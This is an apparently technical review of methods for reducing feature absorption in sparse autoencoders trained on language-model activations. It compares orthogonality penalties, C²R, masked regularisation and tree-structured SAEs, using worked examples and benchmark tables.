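An existing TopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B was fine-tuned on maths problems with four penalty weights from 0 to 10⁻⁴, and the language model was then adapted to work with the SAE in place. Overlap fell steadily as the penalty weight rose, and accuracy on a standard set of maths problems did not change significantly.

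The main test replaced the latent for one first name with the latent for another in 3,960 examples, to see whether only the intended concept changed. The new name appeared in the model's answer about 74.9% of the time with the strongest orthogonality penalty and 62.2% of the time with no penalty.

This is evidence that less overlap makes interventions cleaner, but Miller and colleagues don't measure absorption. They mention it only as a reason to doubt that SAE latents are basic units. Their experiments swap first names, which are siblings rather than parent and child, so the results can't show whether a general latent fires on all the cases it should. Running the first-letter task on their four SAEs would show whether absorption falls steadily as the penalty rises, a test of γ that *OrtSAE* doesn't include.

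## Does changing how training treats co-occurring features reduce absorption?

Two methods from 2026 are meant to change what an SAE learns about features that occur together. C²R (Cross-sample Consistency Regularization) adds a penalty computed over a whole batch of inputs. It cuts absorption by two thirds or more compared with BatchTopK, a slightly larger reduction than OrtSAE's orthogonality penalty achieves. Masked regularisation replaces random words in the training text with dots. Its gains are smaller and less consistent, and its developers have tested it only on Matryoshka SAEs.

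### The mark that absorption leaves

Absorption changes both the decoder directions of two latents and the inputs on which they fire. Suppose a parent concept is present alone on 20% of inputs and together with its child on another 5%. Without absorption, their latents fire together on that 5%. With full absorption, the decoder directions overlap and the latents never fire together, even though the concepts still co-occur on 5% of inputs.

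OrtSAE acts only on the decoder directions. It is harder to base a loss on which latents fire together, because the parent's and child's latents fire together in a correct SAE. A loss that simply discouraged this would push training towards absorption.

### How C²R works

Jin and colleagues trace absorption to sparsity rules that treat each input separately. On the word "short", it makes no difference to the loss that the "starts with S" latent already handles the same concept on other inputs. C²R therefore looks at each latent's activations across the batch. For latent i, it computes the norm

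‖zᵢ‖ = √(sum of the latent's squared activations over the batch)

It then finds the latent j whose decoder direction is most similar to that of i, and calls their cosine similarity ρ (or sets ρ to zero if the cosine is negative). The penalty is the average over all latents of

ρ²(‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖)

C²R adds this average, multiplied by a weight λ, to the ordinary SAE loss. Because of the factor ρ², a latent orthogonal to its nearest neighbour adds nothing to the penalty.

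The argument for using norms comes from the Minkowski inequality, which states that ‖u + v‖ ≤ ‖u‖ + ‖v‖ for any two lists of numbers u and v. If an SAE splits one concept between two latents, with one firing at 1 on the first of two inputs and the other firing at 1 on the second, their L2 norms add up to 2. A single latent that fires at 1 on both inputs has an L2 norm of √2 (about 1.41), so penalising the sum of norms favours keeping the concept in one latent. An L1 penalty would be 2 in both cases.

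Absorption is less straightforward. Take a batch of two inputs, one with only the parent and one with parent and child, all at strength 1. As before, δ is the share of the parent that the child's latent supplies, and decoder directions have length 1. (Jin and colleagues call this share α. Their formula for the child's decoder direction swaps α and 1 − α, but their activations match the ones used here.) The figures are this reference's own calculation:

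| | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent on the two inputs | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| Child's latent on the two inputs | 0, 1 | 0, 1.118 | 0, 1.414 |
| L1 cost | 3 | 2.618 | 2.414 |
| Sum of the two norms | 2.414 | 2.236 | 2.414 |
| Gate, ρ² | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C²R penalty | 0 | 0.447 | 1.207 |

Unlike the L1 penalty, the sum of norms is the same with no absorption as with full absorption, and it is lowest halfway between them. So the norms remove the reward for full absorption, but in this example only the gate penalizes absorption.

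The norms do more when the parent often appears without the child. If the batch had 100 inputs with only the parent, the parent's latent would already have a norm of 10, and firing on one more input would raise it by just 0.05. Having the child's latent supply the parent instead would add 0.41. In general, if A is the parent's total squared strength on inputs without the child, and B is the child's total squared strength, the sum of norms rises with δ only when

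δ ≥ 1/(1 + √(A/B))

Jin and colleagues say C²R is theoretically guaranteed to protect against absorption when this condition holds. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, they found that 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs met the condition, and that absorption was slight in the rest.

This is good evidence that the norms push against absorption once it is substantial, but it doesn't show that they would remove it. The median ratio A/B was 81.56, which puts the boundary at δ ≈ 0.10. Below that, the sum of norms pushes towards slightly more absorption. The gate still makes the whole penalty smallest at δ = 0, but the gate is close to zero near that point, so the penalty is very weak there.

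C²R therefore looks more like OrtSAE than its derivation suggests. Both penalise the squared cosine between nearest neighbours, and C²R also weights it by how much the two latents fire. Jin and colleagues describe this as penalising the co-activation of similar latents, but the weight doesn't depend on whether the two latents fire on the same inputs. Shuffling one latent's activations across the batch would leave the penalty unchanged.

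Weighting by activation may still help with latents like the one for "short", which fire strongly but overlap only slightly with their parent. If the child in the two-input example is five times as strong as the parent, the squared cosine under full absorption falls from 0.5 to 0.038, a factor of 13. The C²R penalty falls only from 1.207 to about 0.235, a factor of 5, because the child's larger norm partly offsets the lower cosine.

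### Does C²R spare rare features?

Jin and colleagues argue that a uniform penalty can push a rare or newly formed latent away from a valid direction before it has settled. Under C²R, such a latent has a small norm, which weakens the push. But the penalty adds the norms of both latents in a pair, so the push weakens only a little when a rare latent's nearest neighbour fires often. This is useful for reducing absorption, because the penalty needs to affect pairs of a rare child and a common parent.

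The share of dead latents supports the argument to some extent. In tests on Gemma-2-2B, 4.61% of OrtSAE's latents were dead, compared with 0.90% for C²R and 0.06% for BatchTopK. This also settles whether dead latents could explain the drop in absorption, which *OrtSAE* left open, because 4.61% is far too few to explain a drop of more than half.

Jin and colleagues also compared absorption with how common each first letter is. Rare letters such as Q, J and X had absorption rates below 0.1, no higher than those of common letters, and the correlation between frequency and absorption was weakly positive (Pearson 0.30, p = 0.135; Spearman 0.40, p = 0.041). But they label the SAE in this test as BatchTopK, apparently without C²R, in which case the test doesn't measure how the penalty affects rare features.

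### How much C²R reduces absorption

The main experiments add C²R to BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents, trained on 500 million tokens at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Like the faster version of OrtSAE, C²R compares latents within random chunks and applies its penalty on every fifth step. Jin and colleagues also retrained BatchTopK, Matryoshka and OrtSAE, with five random seeds for each design at an L0 of 100. The ± values are 95% confidence intervals:

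| | Absorption | Main latents per letter | Cosine with nearest neighbour | Interpretability | KL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 1.096 | 0.333 | 0.931 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.067 | 0.187 | 0.931 | 0.9597 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 1.058 | 0.104 | 0.930 | 0.9615 |
| C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.038 | 0.099 | 0.931 | 0.9628 |

The cosine is the paper's measure of feature composition. Interpretability is how accurately a language model can use a short description of a latent to predict when it fires. The KL score measures how well the SAE's reconstruction preserves the language model's output when it replaces the model's activations, and 1 is perfect.

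C²R has 66% less absorption than BatchTopK, a difference well outside the uncertainty. It also has the fewest main latents per letter, so splitting letters among more latents doesn't explain the lower absorption. The reduction in splitting is tiny, though, from an average of 28.5 main latents across the 26 letters for BatchTopK to 27 for C²R.

The retest of OrtSAE is valuable because it comes from a different group. It found a 57% reduction relative to BatchTopK, the same percentage that Korznikov and colleagues reported for Gemma's layer 20. C²R did slightly better, but the two confidence intervals overlap considerably. Single runs in other settings help to decide whether the advantage is real:

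| Absorption | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | OrtSAE | C²R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.109 | 0.021 | 0.035 | 0.026 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 20 | 0.147 | 0.035 | 0.098 | 0.041 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 20 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12, 1 billion tokens | 0.215 | 0.024 | 0.106 | 0.065 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12, trained on The Pile | 0.192 | 0.016 | 0.063 | 0.040 |

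Judging from the five-seed intervals, single runs of OrtSAE or C²R have a standard deviation of about 0.016, so two single runs could easily differ by 0.04 by chance. Only the gap on Llama is clearly larger than that. But C²R probably does have a small advantage, since it has less absorption than OrtSAE in all five rows and in the main comparison. If the two were equally good, that would happen only about once in 64 times.

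The Matryoshka SAE still has the least absorption everywhere except on Qwen, where BatchTopK already has almost none. Jin and colleagues prefer C²R because they find that nesting harms reconstruction. By their KL score, the harm is slight at Gemma's layer 12, and the two designs tie at 0.9727 at layer 20. On Llama, C²R scores 0.9858 and Matryoshka 0.9853. These small differences are a weak reason to choose C²R over a design with roughly half its absorption at Gemma's layer 12, although C²R doesn't require choosing the sizes of nested blocks.

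C²R also scores higher than OrtSAE on Spurious Correlation Removal (0.105 against 0.086) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (0.023 against 0.006), but neither gap means much. Chanin measured how much scores on these metrics change when only the evaluation's random seed changes. On his test SAE, even at the least noisy settings he lists, two single scores had to differ by at least 0.031 on the first metric and 0.039 on the second to be distinguishable from seed noise.

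### What the ablations show

Jin and colleagues varied the penalty strength λ, which *OrtSAE* did not do. Absorption fell from 0.193 at λ = 0.1 to 0.173 at 0.5, 0.135 at 1, 0.059 at 5 and 0.043 at 10. This steady decline is strong evidence that the penalty causes the reduction. The KL score stayed at about 0.963 up to λ = 5, the value they chose for their experiments, and fell to 0.952 at λ = 10.

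Two further ablations remove parts of the penalty:

| | Absorption | Cosine with nearest neighbour | Interpretability | KL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.199 | 0.332 | 0.921 | 0.960 |
| C²R | 0.059 | 0.099 | 0.924 | 0.963 |
| C²R on all pairs, not only nearest neighbours | 0.026 | 0.566 | 0.949 | 0.944 |
| C²R without the cosine gate | 0.052 | 0.433 | 0.987 | 0.844 |

Without the gate, C²R penalises the norms of all latents, including unrelated ones, and the SAE's reconstructions become much worse. Removing the gate also makes the penalty about a hundred times larger at the same λ, because a typical nearest-neighbour cosine of 0.1 gives a gate of 0.01. The low absorption in the no-gate row therefore doesn't establish that the norms work on their own. A fair test would lower λ until the KL score returned to 0.96, and then measure absorption.

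Both ablations lowered absorption even though they made decoder directions more similar than in BatchTopK, which is further evidence that decoder overlap alone is a poor predictor of absorption. The SAE with the worst reconstructions had the highest interpretability score, so a high interpretability score doesn't mean that a change is harmless.

C²R also reduced absorption in other base designs, from 0.268 to 0.075 in TopK SAEs and from 0.141 to 0.085 in AbsTopK, which lets latents take negative values. Adding it to OrtSAE lowered absorption only from 0.061 to 0.052, a difference well within the noise of single runs. For absorption, this combined result fits better with the two penalties doing much the same thing than with Jin and colleagues' interpretation that they are complementary.

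### Masked regularisation

Masking changes the training data instead of the loss. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) replace each token of the training text with "…" with 30% probability, then train the SAE on the language model's activations for the altered text. They argue that when tokens often occur together, SAEs take a shortcut by merging a general concept into a more specific one. Random masking breaks up these combinations, so the shortcut should help less often.

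They present the method as suitable for any SAE architecture, but every SAE in their experiments is a Matryoshka BatchTopK SAE with 4,096 latents. There is no result yet for masking *without* nested dictionaries. They trained on 500 million tokens for each of two models, at layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They report one minus full absorption, which this table converts back to absorption, in percent:

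| | L0 = 20 | L0 = 40 | L0 = 80 | L0 = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, no masking | 13.9 | 8.4 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| Pythia-160M, masking | 11.5 | 6.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, no masking | 9.2 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, masking | 5.4 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.0 |

On Pythia, masking reduces absorption at every L0, by 17% to 33%. On Gemma, it reduces absorption by 41% at an L0 of 20 and by 53% at 40, but increases it at 80 and 160. Narayanaswamy and colleagues report no repeated runs, but judging by the C²R paper's five Matryoshka runs, single runs might differ by about 1.5 percentage points by chance. The reduction on Gemma at an L0 of 20 is well above that, while the changes at 40 and 80 are about that size. The benefit is therefore fairly credible for very sparse SAEs and doubtful elsewhere.

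A higher masking rate reduced absorption further. On Pythia at an L0 of 20, absorption fell from 13.9% with no masking to 12.6%, 11.5% and 10.4% at rates of 20%, 30% and 50%. Explained variance fell too, from 72.2% to 69.5%. At the standard rate of 30%, masking lowered explained variance by at most 0.9 points, and at an L0 of 160 it raised explained variance by about a point on both models.

These SAEs had little absorption to remove, because nesting already protects parent features from absorption and, with only 4,096 latents, fewer can represent specific words. A BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents would be a much harder and more useful test of masking.

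The other benchmark scores are mixed. Sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents detect a concept, improved by about 2 points on Pythia at L0s of 20 and 40. On Gemma, it rose by 4 points at an L0 of 40 and fell slightly at the other three L0s. In Chanin's audit, the smallest reliable difference was 3.5 points when probing with one latent and 1.2 points with five. Spurious Correlation Removal rose by 11.8 points on Pythia at an L0 of 160, but changed little or fell slightly in several other settings.

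Narayanaswamy and colleagues also trained probes on the SAEs' latents and tested them on eight datasets that differed from the training data. With an L0 of 20, masking improved the average result by 1.48% on Pythia and 2.4% on Gemma, though probes on the language model's own activations still did better. These gains are encouraging for robustness, but a probe can improve without any change in absorption because it can combine several latents.

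### Accidental and logical co-occurrence

The argument for masking is harder to apply to the first-letter task because "short" always starts with S. Masking therefore removes both the parent feature (starts with S) and the child feature (the word "short"), or neither. With the earlier figures, a masking rate of 30% would reduce the share of inputs with both features from 5% to 3.5%, and the share with only the parent from 20% to 14%. The child still never occurs without the parent, so absorption improves sparsity by just as much each time "short" appears.

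Masking can weaken co-occurrence that comes from context. For example, "tablespoon" often appears in recipes. If the surrounding words are masked, the language model has less evidence that the text is a recipe, so the "recipe" feature will more often be weak or absent when "tablespoon" appears. An SAE that had merged the two would then make errors, much as in the toy world where the child appeared with its parent only 95% of the time. But masking the context can't break the link between "short" and S, because "short" always starts with S.

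Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, build hierarchy and correlation separately into artificial data with 16,384 known features. Unlike a child feature in a hierarchy, which occurs only with its parent, correlated features can also occur alone. Strengthening the correlations made latents only slightly less accurate as detectors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the hierarchy, which they call a more extreme form of correlation, and overlap between feature directions mattered more. They don't report absorption, but their result gives little reason to expect that removing accidental correlations alone would reduce it much.

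Since the first-letter link remains after masking, at least part of the measured gain must come from something else. Changing the context may make first-letter features vary more in strength, which could turn full absorption into partial absorption, as in the toy simulations. Narayanaswamy and colleagues report only full absorption, so this shift would look like a reduction in absorption even if the child's latent still supplied most of the parent feature.

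The gain could also come from a higher L0 on ordinary words. The SAE appears to train on every position in the altered text, including those with dots. These positions are probably easier to reconstruct, so BatchTopK can use fewer latents on them and more on other tokens. If each position with dots used 10 latents and the overall average were 20, the remaining tokens would get about 24 each. The threshold set during training would then let more latents fire on normal text, which is enough by itself to reduce absorption. The higher explained variance at an L0 of 160 fits this explanation, though the lower values on Pythia at 20 and 40 don't. Measuring L0 on unmasked text would be an easy check.

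Accidental correlations may matter more for feature hedging, in which an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features. In the toy experiments of *Feature Hedging* (2025), SAEs with enough latents learned the true features even when they were correlated. The SAEs in the masking experiments have only 4,096 latents, so they probably hedge a good deal. Masking could therefore improve probes and robustness by reducing hedging, even if it doesn't reduce absorption. To separate the effects on hedging and absorption, one could compare how masking affects first letters with how it affects a context-dependent parent concept, such as "recipe".

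### Could a loss penalise co-activation directly?

No published work appears to report absorption for an SAE trained with a direct penalty on co-activation or correlation between latents. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) addresses correlation differently, by transforming the activations before training. It evaluates its SAEs on five SAEBench metrics, but not on absorption.

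*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) is the closest match. It trains a small second SAE to reconstruct the decoder directions of the first. Training penalizes the first SAE for each direction that the second can reconstruct easily, since such a direction is probably a mixture of others. On GPT-2 large, this reduced the average co-occurrence of latents by 7.5% and raised an automated interpretability score by 7.6%, but it also raised reconstruction error by 9.3%. A stronger penalty increased co-occurrence.

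Levinson measures co-occurrence with the phi coefficient, φ, a correlation between two latents that counts only whether each one fires. He averages its absolute value over all pairs and treats a lower average as a sign that each latent stands for a single concept. But absorption can also lower the value for a parent and its child. In the example where the parent appears alone on 20% of inputs and with its child on 5%, φ is about 0.40 if both latents fire correctly. Under full absorption they never fire together, and φ is about −0.11. A loss that minimised the absolute value of φ would therefore reward absorption. Parents and children are only a small share of Levinson's 209 million pairs, so his 7.5% doesn't show whether absorption rose or fell.

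## Do tree-structured autoencoders reduce absorption?

Tree-structured SAEs have much less absorption than plain SAEs and, in tests so far, about as little as a Matryoshka SAE or less. A tree assigns each specific latent to a more general one and lets the specific latent fire only when the general one does. This prevents the specific latent from firing in place of its assigned general latent, though not necessarily in place of other general latents. C²R and masking can only discourage such replacement. But the two main tree designs, H-SAE and Tree SAE, also train their general latents to reconstruct the input without the specific ones, much as the Matryoshka SAE does, and this training may explain more of the reduction in absorption than the tree does.

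### What the parent rule changes

The rule is older than SAEs. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) call it a standard assumption in hierarchical sparse coding, which Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues worked on in 2010 and 2011.

The two-feature example shows what the rule does to the incentive for absorption. (The calculation is this reference's own.) When parent and child are both present, the parent's latent fires at 1 − δ and the child's latent supplies the remaining share δ of the parent. Without the rule, the SAE can set δ to 1 and rebuild the input with one latent instead of two. With the rule, a silent parent also switches off the child's latent, and the SAE outputs nothing:

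| Parent's latent fires at | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active latents without the rule | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Active latents with the rule | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Squared error with the rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| L1 cost with the rule (decoder directions of length 1) | 2 | 1.618 | 1.417 | 0 |

The SAE now needs two active latents to rebuild this input, whatever the value of δ, so absorption no longer lowers L0. An L1 penalty still encourages absorption, because the penalty keeps falling as the parent's latent gets weaker and the rule only requires that latent to be above zero. An SAE trained with an L1 penalty could therefore leave the parent's latent at 0.01, which satisfies the rule but is nearly useless for detecting the concept.

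If a TopK SAE first selects its k strongest general latents and then lets only their children fire, it will rarely select a parent with an activation of 0.01, and that parent's child can't fire either. H-SAE and Tree SAE both use TopK, so they are probably less prone to such weak parents than an SAE that relies on an L1 penalty.

### H-SAE attaches a small SAE to each latent

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build a tree with two levels. The top level is an ordinary TopK SAE, which picks the 32 strongest latents on each input. Each of these then calls its own low-level SAE, which works in three steps:

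1. It projects the input down to 4 or 8 dimensions.
2. It keeps the strongest of its 16 or 64 latents and drops the rest.
3. It projects the result back to full size and adds it to the output.

The design follows the geometry that Park and colleagues found. The "dog" latent is in the top level, and its low-level SAE represents what distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

Training puts little pressure on low-level latents to absorb their parent. Each active top-level latent comes with one low-level latent that doesn't count toward the 32, so using it doesn't displace other concepts. Silencing the parent would free one of the 32 places but also silence the low-level latent.

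The loss has four terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + 0.1‖x − x̂_top‖² + 0.1 × (bi-orthogonality penalty) + 0.001 × (L1 penalty)

Here x̂_top is the output of the top level alone. Muchane and colleagues added this term so that top-level latents would be meaningful on their own, rather than only selecting which low-level SAE to use. The term is also a weak version of the Matryoshka loss. In the two-feature example, if a low-level latent supplies a share δ of its parent, the term adds 0.1δ² to the loss, a tenth of what a Matryoshka SAE would add.

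The bi-orthogonality penalty sounds like OrtSAE's penalty but works differently. It pushes the encoder direction of each top-level latent to be orthogonal to the decoder directions of the others. Absorption satisfies this perfectly. In the two-feature example, the parent's encoder direction is f₁ − δf₂ and the child's decoder direction is f₂ + δf₁, so

(f₁ − δf₂)·(f₂ + δf₁) = δ − δ = 0

The child's encoder direction f₂ is also orthogonal to the parent's decoder direction f₁, so by this reference's calculation the penalty is zero at every δ and doesn't reduce this kind of absorption. Muchane and colleagues don't claim that it does. They wanted it to reduce redundancy, weren't sure it succeeded, and kept it because it left very few latents dead.

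The tree also saves a lot of computation, because only 32 of the low-level SAEs run on any input. Take 16,384 top-level latents with 16 low-level latents each, on Gemma-2-2B's activation vectors of 2,304 entries. The top-level encoder needs about 38 million multiplications, and the low-level SAEs add about 0.6 million. The encoder of a flat SAE with the same total of 278,528 latents would need about 640 million. (These counts are also this reference's own.)

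### How H-SAE performs

Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, using a billion activation vectors from Wikipedia articles in many languages. Their baseline was a TopK SAE with as many latents as the H-SAE's top level. The H-SAE reconstructed activations better at every size they tested, and the version with 64 low-level latents matched a plain SAE that took four times as much computation.

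On SAEBench's first-letter task, H-SAE had less absorption than the plain SAE, and its absorption grew more slowly with width. Muchane and colleagues show this only in a chart. They measure the share of the letter's direction that a single latent doesn't account for, so harmless splitting would also raise the score. They don't say whether the test includes the low-level latents. If it doesn't, a low-level latent could represent the letter without raising the score.

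The comparison also favours H-SAE because it can use more active latents per input: 32 at the top level and up to 32 more below, against 32 in total for the plain SAE. Absorption falls as the number of active latents (L0) rises, so a plain SAE with k = 64 might close part of the gap in absorption. The effective difference in L0 may be smaller than these counts suggest, because many low-level latents fire very weakly. In a small test on Gemma's output vectors, some fired at about 0.0001 while their parents fired at 0.1 to 0.5.

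A second test looked for duplicate latents in different languages, such as separate latents for French and English full stops. The researchers translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, then scored how much the eight strongest latents on the last token differed between languages, from 0 (the same eight latents) to 16 (no overlap). English and French scored 8.4 in the H-SAE and 9.8 in the plain SAE, and the other five language pairs showed similar improvements. This is modest evidence that the H-SAE splits features less, though the test doesn't check whether a parent fires on all of its children.

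Muchane and colleagues assess interpretability mostly through examples, because they consider automated ratings misleading for abstract concepts. One top-level latent fires on words about marriage and has low-level latents for divorce, engagement and marriage itself. Another covers the Bay Area, with a low-level latent for Stanford. We would hope to see families like these, but examples can't show how common they are.

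### Why firing together doesn't make a family

A tree is only as good as its assignments. Cao, Nhat and colleagues argue in *Tree SAE* that the usual way to find parents and children produces many false pairs. It uses *activation coverage*, which is

coverage = inputs on which both latents fire / inputs on which the child fires

and treats two latents as parent and child if the coverage is close to 1. But a latent that fires on a large share of all text will cover almost anything. In one of their SAEs, a latent with no clear meaning fired on 20% of tokens and had perfect coverage of many unrelated latents.

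Weak activations cause the same problem in more specific latents. Another latent fired mainly on expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning". Two of its supposed children fired on narrower kinds of time expression, but a third fired on "Republican" and "Democrat". The parent also fired weakly on those words, and coverage gives weak and strong activations equal weight.

Cao and colleagues therefore add a *reconstruction condition*. They train a linear probe to recognise the inputs on which the child fires, and use its direction d* as the true direction of the child's concept. With d_p and d_c as the decoder directions of parent and child, the score is

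min(d*·d_p, d*·d_c)

The score is high only if both latents point towards the child's concept. The latent for political parties does not score high because the time latent has little to do with "Republican".

This condition rejects unrelated pairs, but it can't detect partial absorption. Suppose the probe finds the sum of the two features in the two-feature example. The parent's cosine with it is 0.707 at every δ, while the child's rises from 0.707 to 1 as it absorbs more of the parent. The lower of the two stays at 0.707, so the score never changes. Coverage is also perfect for any δ below 1. A pair can therefore meet both conditions while the child's latent supplies nearly all of the parent's direction. (This check is the reference's own too.)

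### How Tree SAE builds its tree

Tree SAE divides its latents into two or four layers. Latents in the first layer can fire freely. Each latent in a later layer has at most one parent, in an earlier layer. The SAE sets a latent to zero whenever its parent is off. In a tree with four layers, a latent in the last layer may have three ancestors, all of which must be on for it to fire.

The loss adds up one squared error per layer:

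‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − (x̂₁ + x̂₂)‖² + …

where x̂₁ is the output of the first layer, x̂₂ that of the second, and so on. This has the same form as the Matryoshka loss, with layers in place of blocks. Tree SAE is therefore not really an alternative to nested dictionaries. It is a nested SAE with a parent rule added.

The tree changes during training. A latent whose parent rarely fires gets little training and may die, so every few thousand steps the algorithm assigns dead latents to new parents. For each parent, it adds up the loss on all inputs where that parent fires, then distributes the available children so that each gets as large a share of this loss as possible. If two parents have losses of 6 and 3 and there are three children to place, the first parent gets two and the second gets one, so each child's share is 3. Halfway through training, the latents that are still dead are detached from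 their parents and can fire whether or not another latent does. In a test with four layers, reassignment brought the share of dead latents close to zero, while without it 8% of the third layer stayed dead.

The algorithm moves a dead latent to wherever there is unexplained error, and the latent then learns whatever reduces that error. A live latent keeps its parent, even if another would suit it better. The algorithm never compares what two latents mean, so it has no step for placing "short" under "starts with S".

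### What the proposition proves

Cao and colleagues compare their loss with the ordinary one for a single concept. Let the input be d*, the true direction of the child's concept. The parent's latent fires at strength α and the child's at strength β, so the two losses are

tree loss = ‖αd_p − d*‖² + ‖αd_p + βd_c − d*‖²

ordinary loss = ‖αd_p + βd_c − d*‖²

Write S_p and S_c for the cosines of the parent's and child's decoder directions with d*. Set α and β to their best values and assume that the two decoder directions are nearly orthogonal. (In tests on GPT-2, parents and children with perfect coverage had an average absolute cosine of only 0.044.) Leaving out a small term for their remaining overlap, the losses become

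tree loss ≈ 2 − 2S_p² − S_c²

ordinary loss ≈ 1 − S_p² − S_c²

The parent counts twice as much in the tree loss because it contributes to both reconstructions. Putting in three cases shows the effect:

| | S_p | S_c | Tree loss | Ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent unrelated to the child's concept | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both contribute equally | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Parent represents the child's concept by itself | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

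The ordinary loss is zero in all three cases, so it can't rule out the unrelated parent. The tree loss is highest for the unrelated parent, which supports Cao and colleagues' claim that it favours related pairs. But it is lowest when the parent learns the child's concept and makes the child's latent redundant, which they acknowledge is possible. In practice, a parent such as "starts with S" must also help to reconstruct thousands of other words, which should stop it from becoming a latent for "short". The proposition leaves out those other words, so it doesn't directly address absorption.

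The proof also makes little use of the tree. The parent rule is needed only for the assumption that both latents fire on the concept, and the rest follows from the extra squared error. The same argument would hold for any two latents in different blocks of a Matryoshka SAE that fire together.

In the two-feature example, which includes inputs with only the parent, absorption adds δ² to the tree loss, just as in a Matryoshka SAE. The parent rule additionally blocks only δ = 1, the value that the nested loss already penalizes most.

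### Tree SAE against Matryoshka

The main experiments use layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents and L0 values from 32 to 80. They are a good test of the parent rule because Cao and colleagues gave the Tree and Matryoshka SAEs the same layer sizes and nearly the same number of active latents in each layer. The two designs differ mainly in the parent rule and the reassignment of dead latents.

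Tree SAE and Matryoshka did about equally well on absorption and splitting, and both did clearly better than a plain TopK SAE. Tree SAE was slightly worse than Matryoshka on feature composition but much better than TopK. At about 6,000 latents and an L0 of 8, Tree SAE had less absorption, splitting and composition than Matryoshka, but the difference mostly disappeared at about 49,000 latents and an L0 of 64. Cao and colleagues publish these scores only as charts, without the numbers, so small differences are hard to judge. Still, if adding a parent rule to a nested SAE barely changes absorption at most sizes, the nesting is probably responsible for most of the improvement over TopK.

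The rule seems to help the tree itself more. To test the parent-child pairs, Cao and colleagues sampled 100 general latents from each SAE and trained a probe for each supposed child. A pair passed if both decoder directions were among the five in the whole SAE that best matched the probe. Tree SAE had substantially more passing pairs than any other design, and using its own tree to find them worked slightly better than a search based on coverage. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they seem to cover different cases.

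Tree SAE also reconstructed activations better than both Matryoshka and TopK. This is surprising because the design has extra restrictions, and a later comparison on Gemma didn't reproduce the result. Cao and colleagues report that Tree SAE has more dead latents than other designs and that its tree still contains pairs that fail the reconstruction condition.

### An independent comparison on Gemma

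*When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports absorption figures on layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B for two tree-based methods, Tree SAE and HSAE (Luo and colleagues, 2026). HSAE trains several SAEs of different sizes together and links their latents into separate trees. Shen and colleagues compare both methods with their own, AG-SAE, which lets a latent have several parents.

The table's last column gives the share of parent–child relations that passed three tests. The relation had to hold on new text, the child had to improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents supplied, and a language model had to judge that the relation made sense. Plain and Matryoshka SAEs have no tree, so Shen and colleagues built one for them after training.

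| | L0 | Absorption | Explained variance | Interpretability | Valid relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BatchTopK | 50.0 | 51.4% | 0.668 | 80.0 | 40.6% |
| Matryoshka | 50.0 | 12.7% | 0.680 | 81.0 | 22.4% |
| HSAE | 50.0 | 10.2% | 0.665 | 79.9 | 51.1% |
| AG-SAE | 50.1 | 9.2% | 0.670 | 86.4 | 69.6% |
| Tree SAE | 40.8 | 5.1% | 0.663 | 75.1 | 18.8% |

The plain SAE's 51% absorption is far above the roughly 20% that other researchers found for BatchTopK on Gemma, so these numbers are best compared only with each other. Even so, every structured design cut absorption by at least three quarters.

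Tree SAE had the least absorption but also the fewest valid parent-child relations. If most of its parents are wrong, the parent rule can't be what keeps the "short" latent from absorbing "starts with S". The nested loss would protect "starts with S" anyway. A wrong parent might even lower the absorption score by accident. If "short" can fire only when an unrelated latent fires, it will often be off when the word appears, so it can't reliably absorb anything. This would also fit Tree SAE's low interpretability score, though Shen and colleagues don't test the explanation.

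They suggest instead that Tree SAE's lower L0 gives it an advantage on absorption. But SAEBench and Dvořák had both found more absorption at lower L0. Having fewer active latents could help only if many small accidental contributions inflate the absorption score. Tree SAE may also have performed below its best here, because Cao and colleagues recommend different settings for Gemma than for GPT-2.

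HSAE and AG-SAE have an advantage unrelated to their tree structure. The hierarchical designs in this comparison use four scales, which in AG-SAE are four separate dictionaries with 2,048 to 16,384 latents, each reconstructing the input by itself. The smaller dictionaries should have less absorption even without a tree, because they have fewer latents. Training the same four dictionaries without links between them would show how much the links contribute.

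### Moving the parent back

AG-SAE identifies which latents are parents of which and removes the parents' components from the child's decoder direction, without forcing the child's latent off when its parents are inactive. In the two-feature example, it removes δf₁ from the child's decoder direction and raises the parent's activation from 1 − δ back to 1, which leaves the output unchanged. This reverses each step of the construction in the original proof.

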